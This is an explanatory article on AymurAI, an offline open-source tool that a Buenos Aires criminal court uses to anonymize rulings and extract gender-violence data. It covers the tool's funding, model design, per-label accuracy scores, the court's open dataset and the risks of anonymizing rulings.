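# AymurAI: Ivana Feldfeber and DataGénero's open-source tool for anonymizing court rulings and extracting data on gender violence

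## Why a gender data group and a Buenos Aires court built AymurAI

AymurAI is free software that reads Spanish-language court rulings. It marks personal data so that a court can publish the rulings without it, and extracts facts about gender-based violence into a dataset. A court employee checks and corrects its output before the court publishes anything.

The name AymurAI comes from a Quechua word for harvest, according to the A+ Alliance, a feminist technology coalition that backed the project. DataGénero, an Argentine observatory of gender data, built the tool with Criminal Court No. 10 of the City of Buenos Aires (Court 10), which tries crimes, contraventions and misdemeanours. Gender-based violence here means violence against women and LGBTIQ+ people because of their gender. The city's judicial council, the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA, now has its own manual for the software,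 *Manual de uso AymurAI V2.0* (2026), which describes AymurAI as an aid to transparency and open justice.

### Rulings that nobody counts

In a ruling, the judge states in continuous prose who threatened whom, how the two people knew each other, whether children were present and what the court ordered. These facts have no fixed place in the text, so the only way to count them across many rulings is to read every one. The same paragraphs contain names, addresses and identity numbers that the court has to remove before outsiders can read the ruling. Both jobs take staff time, and courts rarely do either.

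In *Datos con perspectiva de género y justicia abierta*, written for the Spotlight Initiative, a United Nations programme against violence towards women and girls, Bercovich y Szulmajster, Feldfeber and colleagues (2021) described Argentina's gender data as fragmented, with gaps in time and missing variables. Researchers could not combine the data into a national picture or compare it with other countries' figures. Several projects in the region already worked with data on femicides, but Feldfeber and her co-authors wanted a fuller picture that included other forms of violence. They observed that attention in the Global North had moved on to publishing gender data, while Latin American organisations were still demanding its collection. In *When data makes a difference* (2025), an interview with the Swedish technical university KTH, Ivana Feldfeber recalled that the records often lacked even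 the victim's gender.

Feldfeber, a data scientist based in Bariloche, in southern Argentina, is DataGénero's co-founder and executive director. The Paris Peace Forum, in its *AymurAI* entry (2025), says the organisation was founded in 2021, but Feldfeber dates the group's first public arguments about AI to 2020, so it was probably active before it became a formal non-profit.

### Court 10 before AymurAI

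Court 10 was publishing its rulings before it had any AI. Marabotto and Casas (2026) tell the story in *El prestigio se recupera con apertura*. Pablo Casas is the court's judge, and Eva Marabotto is a journalist. As a young court employee, Casas had been embarrassed to tell people where he worked, and when he took over Court 10 in 2015 he wanted to spare his staff that embarrassment. Each of his judgments included the formula *regístrese*, an order to enter it in the record, which he read as a duty to make it public too. The court opened a Twitter account and began posting its decisions. Before scanning each one, the staff covered names and other identifying details with white correction fluid.

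The open dataset followed in 2016. Juzgado 10's user guide, *¿Cómo interpretar el set de datos con perspectiva de género?*, explains that it includes every decision since August 2016, whatever the case was about, so researchers can compare gender-based violence with other violent crimes. The guide also warns that a single ruling can take up several rows. This happens when a decision settles several motions or when an accusation includes several acts, as when one person threatens and injures someone and also breaks a no-contact order. Counting each row as a case therefore overstates the number of cases.

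Staff later restructured the data because, as they wrote in Pensamiento Penal (2021), they had come to see that its design needed a gender perspective. Bercovich y Szulmajster and colleagues use that phrase to mean planning, collecting and analysing data with the problems of women and LGBTI+ people in mind. The staff also wanted categories beyond male and female, since Argentine law recognises the gender a person declares. The court released its new unified database on 3 June 2020, the anniversary of the first march of Ni Una Menos, the Argentine movement against femicide.

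Yasmín Belén Quiroga, a lawyer and data analyst, is both secretary of Court 10 and a co-founder of DataGénero. She also co-wrote, with three others, the 2021 Spotlight report that called the court a pioneer in the country and the region, so that praise comes in part from the court's own secretary. The report's comparison with projects abroad is more informative. In Mexico, Equis Justicia para las Mujeres campaigned for open courts but didn't offer a dataset of this kind. Germany's Open Legal Data published decisions by date, so users had to gather and clean the data themselves. Court 10 offered a table that anyone could download and analyse, and another city court, No. 13, had begun to copy the practice.

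The court had also tried automation once before, with an anonymizer called IA² from Cambá, a workers' cooperative that develops software. The Inter-American Development Bank lists Court 10 as the body that put IA² into use, Cambá as the other party involved, and 2019 as the year the use of AI began. Like AymurAI, IA² both removed personal information from documents and extracted details of gender-violence cases, which it arranged in a table that fed the court's open database. The bank reports that as of June 2021 the court had "significantly improved" its anonymization times, but it gives no times or accuracy figure. It lists cultural issues and lack of funding as the project's bottlenecks. It is unclear whether any of IA²'s code or training data went into AymurAI, but the people who planned AymurAI had a working precedent in the same office.

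### Grants, partners and dates

Feldfeber told the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales that DataGénero's rhetoric on AI in 2020 was "perhaps more critical than constructive", and that in 2021 support from a "Fondo Feminista" let the group imagine an AI built on its own principles (quoted in Vergara, 2024, in *Latin America in a Glimpse 2024*). DataGénero says work on AymurAI began in March 2022. It credits the A+ Alliance, the Geneva organisation Women at the Table and the Tecnológico de Costa Rica, a public university.

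These three partners belonged to one funding scheme. Estrada, Sanabria and colleagues, who handled the money at the Costa Rican university, describe how it worked in *Challenges and results of aiding in the construction of a Feminist AI Research Network*. The A+ Alliance, founded in 2019, launched the Feminist AI Research Network in 2020 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). Women at the Table and the Tecnológico de Costa Rica led the alliance from 2021 to 2024. The "Fondo Feminista" in Feldfeber's account is most likely this network, since its grants fit her dates, but she does not identify the fund further.

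A project in the network could pass through three six-month stages, first a paper, then a prototype, then a pilot. The university transferred half of a team's money at the start and the other half after university staff had checked the finished work. IDRC's *Advancing research on feminist artificial intelligence to advance gender equality and inclusion* puts the grant for the whole network at 2 million Canadian dollars over 36 months but does not break it down by project. AymurAI's share must have been small, because the grant also paid for the alliance's operations, three regional hubs and many other research teams.

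The scheme was also slow. The university had to budget in Costa Rican colones, received Canadian dollars and paid most teams in US dollars, so it had to redo its financial reports several times because of exchange rates. Estrada and colleagues admit that the delays disrupted their partners' work, though they do not single out AymurAI.

AymurAI passed all three stages, but the stages, planned at six months each, took more than two years in total. The team wrote its paper in 2022. Marabotto and Casas date the software to 2023, and on 19 July of that year the A+ Alliance presented it as the network's first pilot in *Aymur AI* (2023). In a later notice, also titled *Aymur AI*, the alliance said that the piloting stage was still under way and that a launch event was set for June 2024.

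DataGénero credits the machine learning to collective.ai, a group that designs deep-learning systems, and thanks software cooperatives in general terms. Its page has biographies of Feldfeber, Quiroga and Marianela Ciolfi Felice, an Argentine researcher in human-computer interaction who teaches in Sweden. The page does not name the annotators, who marked up rulings by hand so that a model could learn from them.

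### The plan of 2022

*Feminisms in Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that won the prototype grant, proposed a tool for criminal courts in Argentina and Mexico. According to A+ Alliance's *Data Género's Paper has been selected to go to Prototype*, the paper argues that because outsiders cannot see how courts treat gender-based violence, people distrust the courts, fewer report violence, and fewer get access to justice. Opening the rulings would address that secrecy before cases end in feminicide.

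This is plausible, but AymurAI's own data could not confirm it. A dataset of rulings shows what judges did with the cases that reached them, but it can't measure how much violence there is, because unreported violence leads to no ruling. Vergara notes that women in the region rarely file charges because many distrust the courts, find it hard to think of themselves as victims or have had little chance to learn about the subject.

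The AymurAI team called its stance "anti-solutionist", meaning that it rejected the habit of treating a social problem as something the right software will fix. In practice, this meant the tool would be semi-automated, with court officials approving its output. Before adding a feature, the team would discuss how someone could misuse it, and would drop it if the risks outweighed the benefits and nobody could reduce those risks. The team would also publish its design decisions on GitHub, the code-sharing site, so that outsiders could audit the process.

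The team planned to start on two extractors in the first month, one using hand-written text patterns and one that learned from examples. By the third month it would evaluate them and build the prototype on whichever did better. The categories of information to extract, about fifty in all, held such different kinds of data that many might need their own evaluation measure. The prototype only had to produce an open database of anonymized, human-approved information from Court 10. The team left charts, statistics and the database's long-term maintenance for later. The delay in planning maintenance might matter most to a court considering the tool, since a public dataset loses its value once nobody updates it.

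The Mexican half of the plan seems to have been dropped. By May 2025, KTH's *AymurAI project* (2025), a notice for a talk by Feldfeber, listed Argentina and Costa Rica as the countries using the tool.

### What the team reported about its own work

In 2025 Ciolfi Felice, Feldfeber and their co-authors published *Doing the Feminist Work in AI*, which won a Best Paper award at CHI, the main academic conference on human-computer interaction. They used collaborative autoethnography, in which a group studies its own experience through shared writing, interviews and discussion. According to the abstract on the AymurAI project site, they wanted to show the labour that went into the tool and offer an example to others who might build AI differently from the large companies of the Global North. In *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South*, Payberah highlights the paper's account of care, trust and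 emotional labour, and concludes from it that how people do the work, and who is accountable for it, matters more to feminist AI than any particular tool.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, adds more detail but is a shaky source. It turned a court secretary's joke that with AymurAI "you don't have to make 750 million clicks" into a statistic of 750 million clicks saved a year. Its account of the working conditions is more believable, because it matches what Feldfeber and Casas have described elsewhere. The courts had weak computers and couldn't rely on an internet connection. Labelled rulings were scarce, so the team wrote a module to generate more artificially. The team also found that judges responded better to the promise of AI than to that of feminism, so it kept the interface from looking like a "feminist app".

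That last choice is awkward for the project because the A+ Alliance expected publication to expose misogynistic rulings as well as help victims, and the judges who wrote those rulings have to agree to install the software. Court 10 was an easy first partner because its judge had been publishing rulings for years.

The paper has clear limits as evidence. The people who built a tool are the best witnesses to why they built it and what the work demanded of them, but they are poor judges of whether it works. Judging that requires measurements, which an autoethnography does not provide.

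### Feldfeber's case for a local tool

Feldfeber wants AI that starts from the needs of a particular community and does not "try to sell us things we don't need", as she told Vergara. Court 10 had such a need, because it had committed to maintaining an open dataset that its staff filled in by hand. Feldfeber also wants people to have control, which means knowing where their data are and what others do with them, and not coming to depend on a technology they cannot answer for.

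AymurAI therefore runs on the court's own computers, and Feldfeber told KTH that sensitive data never leave the building or pass to cloud services such as those of OpenAI, Meta or Amazon. In September 2025, Casas stressed to the city judiciary's AI committee that the tool works offline, is free and has open code that anyone can audit, according to the minutes (Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA, *Acta reunion del Comite IA 24 de septiembre*, 2025). The training data are not open because they come from real rulings, but the team offers a synthetic dataset for anyone who wants to train a new model.

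The team also chose not to use large language models. Privacy concerns ruled out sending rulings to an outside server, but a court with powerful enough computers could keep them just as private by running an openly available language model on site. For courts with old computers, a small model that does one job was the practical choice.

Her third demand is fair pay for everyone who works on a system, including those who label the data. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), who share this aim, ran feminist annotation workshops and describe in *Reimagining Data Work* a tension between paying participants for their labour and keeping the relationship from becoming merely transactional. Outsiders can't easily check whether AymurAI meets this demand while its annotators are unnamed and their pay is unpublished.

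Feldfeber told KTH that more data will not solve everything but can lead to better policies and help answer false claims that gender-based violence does not exist. The alliance went further in its *Aymur AI* announcement, suggesting that machine learning might one day use such data to find the patterns that lead to feminicide. AymurAI does not make predictions of that kind, which would require a separate system that would learn only from violence that had reached a court.

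### Named entity recognition and its scores

AymurAI combines fixed rules with named entity recognition, in which software finds and labels particular kinds of text. In the invented sentence "On 3 May 2021 Carlos Ruiz threatened Ana Sosa at her home in Flores," the software should label "3 May 2021" as a date, "Carlos Ruiz" and "Ana Sosa" as names, "threatened" as the conduct and "Flores" as a place. A rule can catch the date, because dates follow a few patterns. "Flores" is harder because it is both a neighbourhood of Buenos Aires and a common surname, and only the words around it show which one the judge meant. A model learns to use those words from examples that people have labelled by hand.

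Three numbers measure how well the model does. Suppose a ruling contains 10 people's names, and the model labels 8 stretches of text as names. Six are people's names, and the other two are the neighbourhood of Flores and a street named after a general.

- Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right: 6 / 8 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the real names that the model found: 6 / 10 = 0.60.
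- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model that labelled every word in the ruling as a name would have a recall of 1 but an F1 score near zero, because its precision would be so low.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a court may care more about one than the other. When staff anonymize a ruling, the two false names only make the text a little harder to read, while the four missed names go online unless the employee catches them. In the dataset, a false label enters a wrong value, while a missed one leaves a blank that the employee may notice. A second model with the scores reversed, 0.60 for precision and 0.75 for recall, would have the same F1 of 0.67 but would be safer for anonymizing rulings.

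## Extracting data on gender violence from a ruling

When AymurAI opens, the user chooses between its two functions, "Anonimizador" for anonymizing rulings and "Set de datos" for extracting data. The two work independently, so a court can build its dataset from rulings it has not yet anonymized.

### From a file to a new row

The Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA's *Manual de uso AymurAI* (2026), updated on 25 August, describes the steps for "Set de datos". An employee starts the program from an icon on a virtual desktop, picks the option "Servidor" and enters an address in the judiciary's web domain, so the analysis seems to run on a central server. In this setup the data cross the judiciary's network, while in Feldfeber's earlier account they never left the court's building.

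The employee loads the ruling, checks that it is the right file and presses "Continuar". When the analysis reaches 100%, "Siguiente" opens a screen with the items the model detected on the left, in light blue, and a form on the right. Clicking a blue item copies it into the form. If the employee wants a different value, they type it into the field.

Suppose a judge wrote that a man threatened his former partner in the kitchen of her flat. The model might highlight "threatened" and "former partner" but miss "kitchen". The employee would click on the first two and type the third. Once the whole form is correct, the employee clicks "Datos correctos" and then "Validar documento", and AymurAI exports the contents as a new row. AymurAI also offers a ruling with invented names and facts so that people can try this without real data.

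Court 10 staff built their dataset by hand, using case files and hearings as well as rulings. According to Juzgado 10, they start from the case file that the prosecutor sends, which includes the original complaint. At the hearing, the judge asks the people involved about their personal details, and staff correct the data if necessary. AymurAI has only the ruling, so if the judge left out the complainant's job or income, no model could extract it. The court's guide mentions a change from October 2023, after the pilot began, but still describes manual entry. Either staff kept entering data by hand alongside AymurAI or nobody updated that passage.

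### How the model labels words

Collective.ai built the extraction model using Flair, a free language-processing library from Humboldt University of Berlin. The model has three parts, each passing its results to the next.

The first step is BETO, a Spanish version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. BETO turns each word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the vector also depends on the rest of the sentence, so "Flores" gets one vector in "Ana Flores" and another in "a flat in Flores".

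The vectors then go into a bidirectional long short-term memory network (BiLSTM), which processes the sentence word by word, once in each direction, keeping a running summary on each pass. For each word, it combines the two summaries into a score for every possible label. The network learns how to score the labels from the court's rulings, so this is the stage where the model learns to recognize a judge's description of an offence.

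Picking the best label for each word separately would produce nonsense, such as a surname cut off from its first name. The last part, a conditional random field (CRF), prevents much of this by scoring whole sequences of labels. If *e* is the BiLSTM's score for a label on a word and *t* is a learned score for one label following another, the score of a sequence *y* is

S(y) = Σ e(word i, yᵢ) + Σ t(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ)

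and its probability is exp S(y) divided by the sum of exp S over all possible sequences. The model outputs the sequence with the highest score.

In an example with invented numbers, the BiLSTM gives "Ana" in "Ana Sosa" a high score for starting a name, but it gives "Sosa" 1.2 for "no label" and 1.0 for "name continues". Based on these scores alone, "Sosa" would get no label. The CRF adds its learned scores of 0.8 for a name continuing after its first word and −0.3 for it stopping there. The total is then 1.8 for "name continues" and 0.9 for "no label", so the model labels "Sosa" as part of the name.

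The fixed rules that Vergara mentions alongside the model need no training examples, because a programmer writes the patterns down.

The examples for the model came from 1,200 rulings by one Argentine criminal court. AymurAI keeps the rulings private. Eight people labelled the examples by hand. The model card, which documents the model, names all eight, unlike DataGénero's page.

### One sentence from the model card

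AymurAI's model card includes a sample sentence from the operative part of a ruling, where the judge states the decision. The judge ends the prosecution of Ezequiel Camilo Marconni because he has completed a period of probation, and dismisses the case. The charges were aggravated minor injuries, simple threats and threats aggravated by the use of weapons. The model labelled eight stretches of the sentence and gave each a confidence score between 0 and 1.

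| Text | Meaning | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTINGUIDA LA ACCIÓN PENAL en este caso por cumplimiento | prosecution ended in this case through completion | Detail of the decision | 0.55 |
| suspensión del proceso a prueba | suspension of proceedings on probation | Subject of the ruling | 0.56 |
| SOBRESEER | to dismiss the case | Detail of the decision | 0.78 |
| EZEQUIEL CAMILO MARCONNI | the accused | Name | 0.65 |
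| lesiones | injuries | Conduct | 0.95 |
| leves agravadas | minor, aggravated | Description of the conduct | 0.88 |
| amenazas | threats | Conduct | 0.96 |
| simples y agravadas por el uso de armas | simple, and aggravated by the use of weapons | Description of the conduct | 0.69 |

The two offences are clear, and the model found both with high confidence. It did less well on the decision. The first passage breaks off mid-phrase, so an employee would have to fix it before adding it to a dataset. The last one covers two offences, simple threats and armed threats, which anyone counting armed threats would need to separate.

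The sentence also contains Marconni's national identity number, which the extraction model left unlabelled because it has no label for identity numbers and the dataset has no column for them. This makes the model unsuitable for anonymizing rulings, and AymurAI has a separate model for that.

The sentence doesn't show whether this was gender-based violence. In Argentine law an injury can be aggravated because the victim was the attacker's partner or on other grounds, and the judge doesn't say here which applies. The employee would have to look for that elsewhere in the ruling.

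The model card reports no test comparing the model's confidence with its actual errors, so a confidence of 0.65 can't be read as a 65% chance that the label is right. The employee probably doesn't see these numbers, since the council's manual mentions only one colour for everything the model detects.

### Scores by label

The AymurAI model card gives precision, recall and F1 for all 24 labels. The table lists them from best to worst F1.

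| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Date of the ruling | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Nationality | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Start time of the hearing | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Name | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Phrases used in verbal aggression | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| End time of the hearing | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Level of education | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
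| Case file number | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Relationship between accused and complainant | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Date of the act | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Type of ruling | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Article infringed | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Conduct | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Subject of the ruling | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gender | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Place of the act | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Setting of the violence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
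| Gender-based violence | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Children in common | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Description of the conduct | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Detail of the decision | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Accused not identified | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Age at the time of the act | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The model does best on items with a standard form. Most of the fields a researcher on gender-based violence would look at first have scores in the lower half. Two of the best scores, for names and dates of birth, don't directly help the public dataset, which has no column for either. The average F1 of 0.73 counts every label equally, so it doesn't show this difference.

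The model almost always finds the insults and threats that a victim reported, perhaps because judges put them in quotation marks. It also does fairly well on the relationship between the accused and the complainant. Its very low score for age matters less because an employee can work out the age from the date of birth and the date of the act.

The employee still has a lot to correct for the gender-based violence label. In a set of rulings with 100 true mentions, the model's recall of 0.59 means it would find 59 and miss 41. With a precision of 0.49, those 59 would be only 49% of everything it highlights, so it would highlight about 120 stretches of text (59 / 0.49), and about 61 of them would be wrong.

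The model finds 47 of every 100 true mentions of place and marks only about 16 false ones. An employee can therefore mostly trust a highlighted place, but a ruling with no highlighted place may still mention where the act happened.

These scores may somewhat understate how useful the model is on the longer labels. Such models are usually scored by exact match, so a highlight one word shorter than the annotator's counts as wrong, even though it still takes the employee to the right place in the text. The model card doesn't describe how the model was scored or how often two annotators agreed with each other. Because the label for gender-based violence is so open to interpretation, a second annotator might have agreed with the model's label in some of the cases counted as errors.

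The card also doesn't give the number of examples behind each score. The perfect precision and 0.50 recall for gender could come from finding one of two mentions in the test rulings, or 100 of 200. A court should put little weight on that row, or on the ones for age and unidentified accused, until it knows how many examples each is based on.

### How old the scores are

The extraction model's last update was on 25 January 2024, according to AymurAI's list of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Changing any of the files counts as an update, so the model itself may be older. Its label descriptions date back to 30 January 2023, according to the history of AymurAI's *flair-ner-spanish-judicial* (2023).

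No newer scores seem to be public. The A+ Alliance described the pilot as having "great accuracy" for Argentine criminal rulings but gave no figures. The council's manual mentions a technical evaluation before the city judiciary approved AymurAI in September 2025, but also gives none. The manual doesn't identify the current version's model, which could be better than the one on the model card.

Language models have improved a great deal since then. *El impacto del ajuste fino de LLaMA en las alucinaciones* (Vargas, González Coene and Escalante, 2025) compared several on extracting named entities from legal documents. Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 reached 61.7% accuracy as released and 79.4% after extra training for the task. The newer 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 reached 76.6% without extra training, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 86.1%. All these models are now several generations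 old.

Those percentages aren't comparable with AymurAI's F1 scores, because the documents and fields were different. The LLaMA-3 result still weakens the case for AymurAI's older design, since a model of that size runs on a single good graphics card. The older design's one clear advantage is that it can only mark words that are in the ruling, while a language model that writes out its answers can invent facts. A fair comparison would require running both kinds of model on the same rulings, which only the court and the developers have.

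### What the employee has to catch

These scores are too low for AymurAI to fill in the dataset alone, so people need to validate its output before the rows are usable. If a court exported the model's output unchecked, errors would be most common in the columns that the project exists to collect.

Employees checking the tool's output can easily see and ignore a false highlight, but a missed mention isn't highlighted, so they have to read the full ruling to find it, which is the work the tool should save them. Busy people also tend to accept a machine's suggestions when checking them, and the form makes this easier because accepting a value takes one click, while replacing it takes typing.

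The field for gender-based violence needs the most care. Juzgado 10 explains that the kinds of violence in a case depend on the context and don't necessarily follow from the offence or the article of the code. For example, a threat between neighbours and a threat by a former husband can come under the same article. Staff take the context from the complaint or from a report by the Supreme Court's Domestic Violence Office. The model therefore has no standard phrase to learn, which probably explains much of its low score.

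Staff fill in about twenty other columns, such as the type of violence and the complainant's income, only if they record that the case has a context of gender-based violence. If an employee wrongly enters "no" in that field, the ruling will also be missing from every analysis that uses those columns.

At Court 10, the secretary, Quiroga, reviews the entries every week as a second check. Another court that installs AymurAI won't necessarily have a data analyst to do this.

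The error rate after validation would be the most useful number for judging the dataset, but neither the court nor DataGénero seems to have published one. A court could measure it with a small test in which one employee processes fifty rulings with AymurAI and another fills in the same form from the full text without it. The two would then settle their differences together. The court would learn how many errors get past the employee using AymurAI and whether the tool saves time.

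### Reading the dataset

The Juzgado 10 guide describes 72 numbered columns, three times the number of labels in the model. They cover the ruling, the offence, the violence, the accused, the complainant, the time and place, and the decision. The last nineteen track any appeal, up to the national Supreme Court. Appeals come after the original ruling, so software can't extract this data from it, and staff have to add the data to the exported row later.

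A single case can take up several rows. Suppose a prosecutor accuses a man of three acts against his former partner, and the judge issues one ruling on protective measures and, months later, another on probation. Each ruling could fill three rows, so the case would take up six. To count rulings, the court advises counting the distinct values of NRO_REGISTRO, the number each ruling gets in the court's register. To count cases, the natural choice is the case file number, N_EXPTE_EJE.

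The columns for types of violence each have four possible values. "Si" and "no" apply only to cases of gender-based violence, "s/d" means that there are no data, and "no_corresponde" means that the case was not one of gender-based violence. Treating "no_corresponde" as a "no" distorts the percentages. In a hypothetical set of 200 rulings, physical violence might be marked "si" in 40, "no" in 20, "s/d" in 10 and "no_corresponde" in 130. Dividing 40 by 200 gives 20%, but only 70 of the rulings concern gender-based violence. Physical violence occurred in 67% of the 60 with an answer, and in between 57% and 71% of all 70, depending on what happened in the 10 without data.

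In the columns for gender, "no_corresponde" has another meaning. There it stands for companies, social media profiles and people whom nobody has identified yet.

A "si" under physical violence means the victim reported it, whether or not the court found it proven. The dataset is therefore better suited to studying the violence women report to courts than the violence judges accept as fact.

The court also separates the type of violence from its setting, or *modalidad*. The types include physical, psychological, economic, sexual and "environmental" violence, which means attacks on objects or animals. The settings include the home, the workplace and the media. The model has a label for the setting, with an F1 of 0.57, but none for the individual types, so only a rule or the employee can fill in the type columns.

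Two columns changed over time. The court added digital violence as a setting in October 2023, so a rise in digital cases after that date may reflect only the new category. It also updates the article numbers in old rows when legislators renumber a code. An article number in the dataset may therefore differ from the one in the ruling, and an employee who clicks on the highlighted number in an old ruling could enter an outdated one.

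The LINK column leads to the published ruling, so anyone can check a row. Comparing about thirty of these rulings with their rows would be a sensible first step for a researcher before relying on any of the weaker fields.

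## Anonymizing a ruling for publication

Each row of Court 10's dataset links to the ruling it came from, so the court has to remove personal data from the ruling before it publishes the row. Staff once did this with correction fluid. AymurAI's other function, "Anonimizador", now anonymizes the ruling first, and an employee then corrects the result.

### Loading, marking and downloading

The employee clicks "Carga el documento" and picks a ruling saved as a Word file (.docx). If an old decision exists only on paper, staff would first have to turn it into text. The steps from there to the end of the analysis are the same as for "Set de datos". AymurAI then shows the ruling with labels on the personal data it found, and the employee chooses which data to hide.

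According to the manual from the Consejo de la Magistratura de la CABA, hovering over a label opens a menu for deleting or replacing it, either in that one place or everywhere it occurs. To hide text the model didn't label, the employee picks a label and selects the text with the mouse. "Anonimizar documento" then creates the public version, and "Descargar documento" saves it. The council's version from eleven months earlier, *Manual de uso de AymurAI por servidores* (2025), gives the same steps.

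Here is an invented passage from a ruling:

> On 14 March 2024, Carlos Ruiz (DNI 20.111.222) went to Ana Sosa's flat at Lavalle 1450 and threatened her. Sosa, who runs the pharmacy in the bus terminal, told her neighbour Meche, who called the police. Ruiz had threatened Sosa before.

With made-up labels, and with the date left visible, the first pass might give this:

> On 14 March 2024, [NAME] (DNI [ID NUMBER]) went to [NAME]'s flat at [ADDRESS] and threatened her. [NAME], who runs the pharmacy in the bus terminal, told her neighbour Meche, who called the police. [NAME] had threatened [NAME] before.

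The model has missed the nickname "Meche", so the employee selects it and adds a label. Even then, the last sentence no longer shows who threatened whom, and anyone who uses the bus terminal can still identify the person who runs the pharmacy.

The option to change a label everywhere saves time but needs care. Suppose the model has labelled the neighbourhood of Flores as a person, and the employee deletes that label throughout the ruling. If a witness is also called Flores, her name could end up in the public version.

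### The anonymizing model

AymurAI anonymizes rulings with a model called *anonymizer-beto-cased-flair*. The developers released it in 2023 and last updated it on 2 October of that year, according to AymurAI's list of models. As the name suggests, it uses the same language model (BETO) and library (Flair) as the extraction model. A tag on its page links it to data from Court 10. The file is only 451 MB, which suits a court with old computers, and its MIT licence lets anyone reuse or adapt it.

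Neither the council's two manuals nor AymurAI's README on GitHub lists the model's labels or gives an accuracy figure. Readers can look for these in the model card and the table of entities in the model's own repository. An employee who has only the manual can't tell which kinds of personal data the model searches for and which it will always leave in the text. The extraction model's scores don't show how accurate the anonymization model is, because the extraction model was trained on a different set of labels.

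### Why a small error rate matters

Suppose a model finds 95% of the names in court rulings, and each miss is independent of the others. If a ruling mentions names 40 times, the chance that the model finds every mention is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so about 87 of 100 such rulings would have at least one name showing when the employee starts checking. For the model to find every name in 90 of the 100, it would have to find 99.7% of the names. These figures are illustrative and don't measure AymurAI's performance, although the extraction model's recall for names is also 95%.

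Real misses are not independent, because a ruling repeats the same few names, and a model that fails to recognize an unusual surname will probably miss it several times. Typing errors and odd formatting also tend to be concentrated in particular documents. In 100 rulings with 40 mentions each, a 5% error rate means 200 misses. If these were scattered at random, they would affect about 87 rulings and leave about 13 with no misses. If the model missed every name in some rulings and none in the others, only five would be affected. The real number is probably in between, so more than 13% of rulings would be fully anonymized, but the worst ones would have many names left visible.

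A single missed name can also identify a person throughout the ruling. If "Ruiz" is left in one sentence on page nine, the reader knows who the accused is on every other page. A court that tests the tool should therefore count the rulings with no misses, as well as measure the share of names found.

The employee can catch many repeated misses by searching the downloaded file for each surname and identity number in the case. The search won't find misspelled names, or nicknames that nobody thought to look for.

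### Three kinds of failure

The Poder Judicial de Córdoba's *Guía para la anonimización de datos personales y compliance en inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the most detailed Argentine account of what can go wrong when anonymizing rulings. The judiciary of Córdoba province adopted it on 14 May for Jurisemia, its search engine for rulings. Córdoba has tested AymurAI, but its staff were still anonymizing by hand when the guide came out.

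The guide says automatic tools can miss second surnames, nicknames, and specific dates and places. Names also appear where an employee may not think to look. A judge might cite an earlier case by a title such as "Juan Pérez, complaint of family violence", which would expose someone with no part in the current case. The guide tells staff to remove such titles and keep only the court, the type and number of the decision, and its date. It also warns about leftover metadata, which in a Word file could include comments or deleted text in tracked changes.

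A name mistakenly left in a published ruling is harder to fix than a gap in the dataset. Córdoba's administrators can withdraw the ruling from Jurisemia, but a search engine may already have indexed it or a reader may have copied it.

The guide illustrates over-removal with the example of a worker who sues after an accident. The court hides the parties' names, the sum claimed, the degree of disability, the date and even the law that applies. Readers of the redacted ruling can't learn how the court decides such cases. The guide's improved version calls the claimant "worker" and restores the rest: the employer Talar SRL, eight million pesos, 23% disability and an accident on 25 April 2020.

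That version is easy to read, but colleagues at Talar would probably know who had an accident that day. It also goes against some of the guide's own advice. Elsewhere, Poder Judicial de Córdoba classes the degree of disability as sensitive health data, lists company names among the details that can identify someone, and advises removing exact dates that the reader doesn't need. The choice is hard because protecting the worker more would make the ruling less useful.

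**Indirect identification.** A reader may recognize a person from the facts that remain, as with the pharmacist in the bus terminal. The guide's examples include the morning-shift teacher at a numbered school in the small town of Villa del Totoral and a doctor with a rare specialty at a town's only hospital. A named entity recognition model could find every name, number and address in a ruling and still leave the victim recognizable, because it labels stretches of text and doesn't work out how many people fit the description as a whole.

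The guide suggests replacing an exact age with a range such as 40 to 45, and a specific job with a general one. AymurAI's manual covers only putting labels on text, so the employee would probably have to make these changes in a word processor.

Court 10's dataset adds a further risk. A row can contain facts about the complainant that staff took from the case file or the hearing but that aren't in the ruling. A reader can combine the row with the ruling, so a court that publishes both has to check them together.

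### What the court still has to decide

Court staff in Córdoba first decide whether a ruling needs anonymization. It does if it contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sexual orientation, or concerns people who need special protection. These include victims of gender-based violence, anyone under 18, and witnesses whom publication could endanger. In some areas of law, the courts anonymize every ruling they publish.

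Staff then decide which details to hide. The guide's rule is to conceal the person's identity but keep the sensitive facts, because they are often part of the judge's reasoning. If a judge relied on a complainant's psychiatric history, staff keep the history and remove her name and anything else that could identify her.

The names of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court experts stay in the ruling, since the public has a right to know who acted in the case. Software that looks for people's names is likely to label these too, and the employee then has to delete those labels. The people the rules protect can also ask to appear under their own names, for which the guide cites a September 2025 decision by the province's highest court in a sexual abuse case.

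For doubtful cases, the guide has a table that combines the likelihood that someone will identify the person with the harm this would do:

| Likelihood of identification | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Intermediate | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Remote | Low risk | Medium risk | Medium risk |

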